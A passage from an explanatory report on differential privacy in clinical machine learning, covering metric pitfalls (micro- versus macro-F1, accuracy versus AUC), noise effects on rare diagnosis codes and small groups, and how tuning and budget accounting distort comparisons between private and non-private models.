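Micro-F1 can hide a complete failure on rare codes because it pools all predictions, so common codes dominate the score. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each code. Suppose 100 codes have 1,000 patients each and 9,900 codes have 10 each. A model that predicts the common codes perfectly and never predicts a rare one has a micro-F1 of 0.67 and a macro-F1 of 0.01. The drop from 0.52 to 0.33 in clinical coding is in micro-F1, so it mostly reflects the common codes.

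Rare outcomes cause the same problem, because always predicting the more common outcome can give high accuracy. Raff and colleagues' KDDA result has an accuracy of 85.3% but an AUC of 0.533, little better than guessing. Zhang and Xie's eye-scan result, described earlier, is another example.

Patients with unusual diagnoses can get predictions that are mostly noise. In the earlier example, if nobody in the training table had a code, noise moved its weight about 0.4 away from zero. For a new patient with four such codes, the random weights add up to about 0.8 above or below zero, which is enough to turn a prediction of 50% into 69% or 31%. Without privacy, all four weights would stay at zero and the prediction at 50%. The weights of common codes are also noisy, but training keeps partly correcting them.

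Small groups can lose privacy as well as accuracy. In the HIV study, the smallest city had the highest epsilon because each participant appeared in a larger share of the batches. Accuracy is also hard to measure in small groups. The test set had only 4 to 35 HIV-positive people per city, and in a city with 4, one missed case lowers the share of cases found by 25 percentage points. Rahman and colleagues call their city-level estimates highly uncertain.

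### What spoils the comparisons

Poor tuning makes the accuracy loss from privacy look larger than it is. Rahman and colleagues first trained with a learning rate of 0.005, and a run with clipping but no noise had an AUC of 0.578. After tuning, which set the neural network's learning rate to 0.2, the same kind of run reached 0.672. That gain of 0.094 is larger than the 0.054 drop from 0.607 without privacy to 0.553 at an epsilon of 8.

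A badly tuned non-private model makes the loss from privacy look too small. The 0.607 for ordinary federated training is lower than the 0.629 to 0.650 that Rahman and colleagues got with loose privacy, so it probably understates what the data can support. In the clinical coding comparison, the best private model and the non-private baseline come from different training methods, so the gap of 0.19 includes the effect of the method as well as that of privacy.

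Tuning on private records also uses privacy budget. Khanna and colleagues list 63 combinations of batch size, learning rate and number of iterations for DP-SGD. If the hospital tried all 63 on its own records and released every result, each run would need about eight times as much noise to keep the total epsilon at 1. Methods that release only the best result use less of the budget, but they still use some. Studies that report only the epsilon of the best run, as Denison and colleagues did for advertising, understate the total.

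Most tests of correlated noise, automatic clipping and training only a subset of weights used photographs, handwritten digits and text. Results on images are weak evidence for tabular data because image networks have spare weights that the hospital's model lacks.
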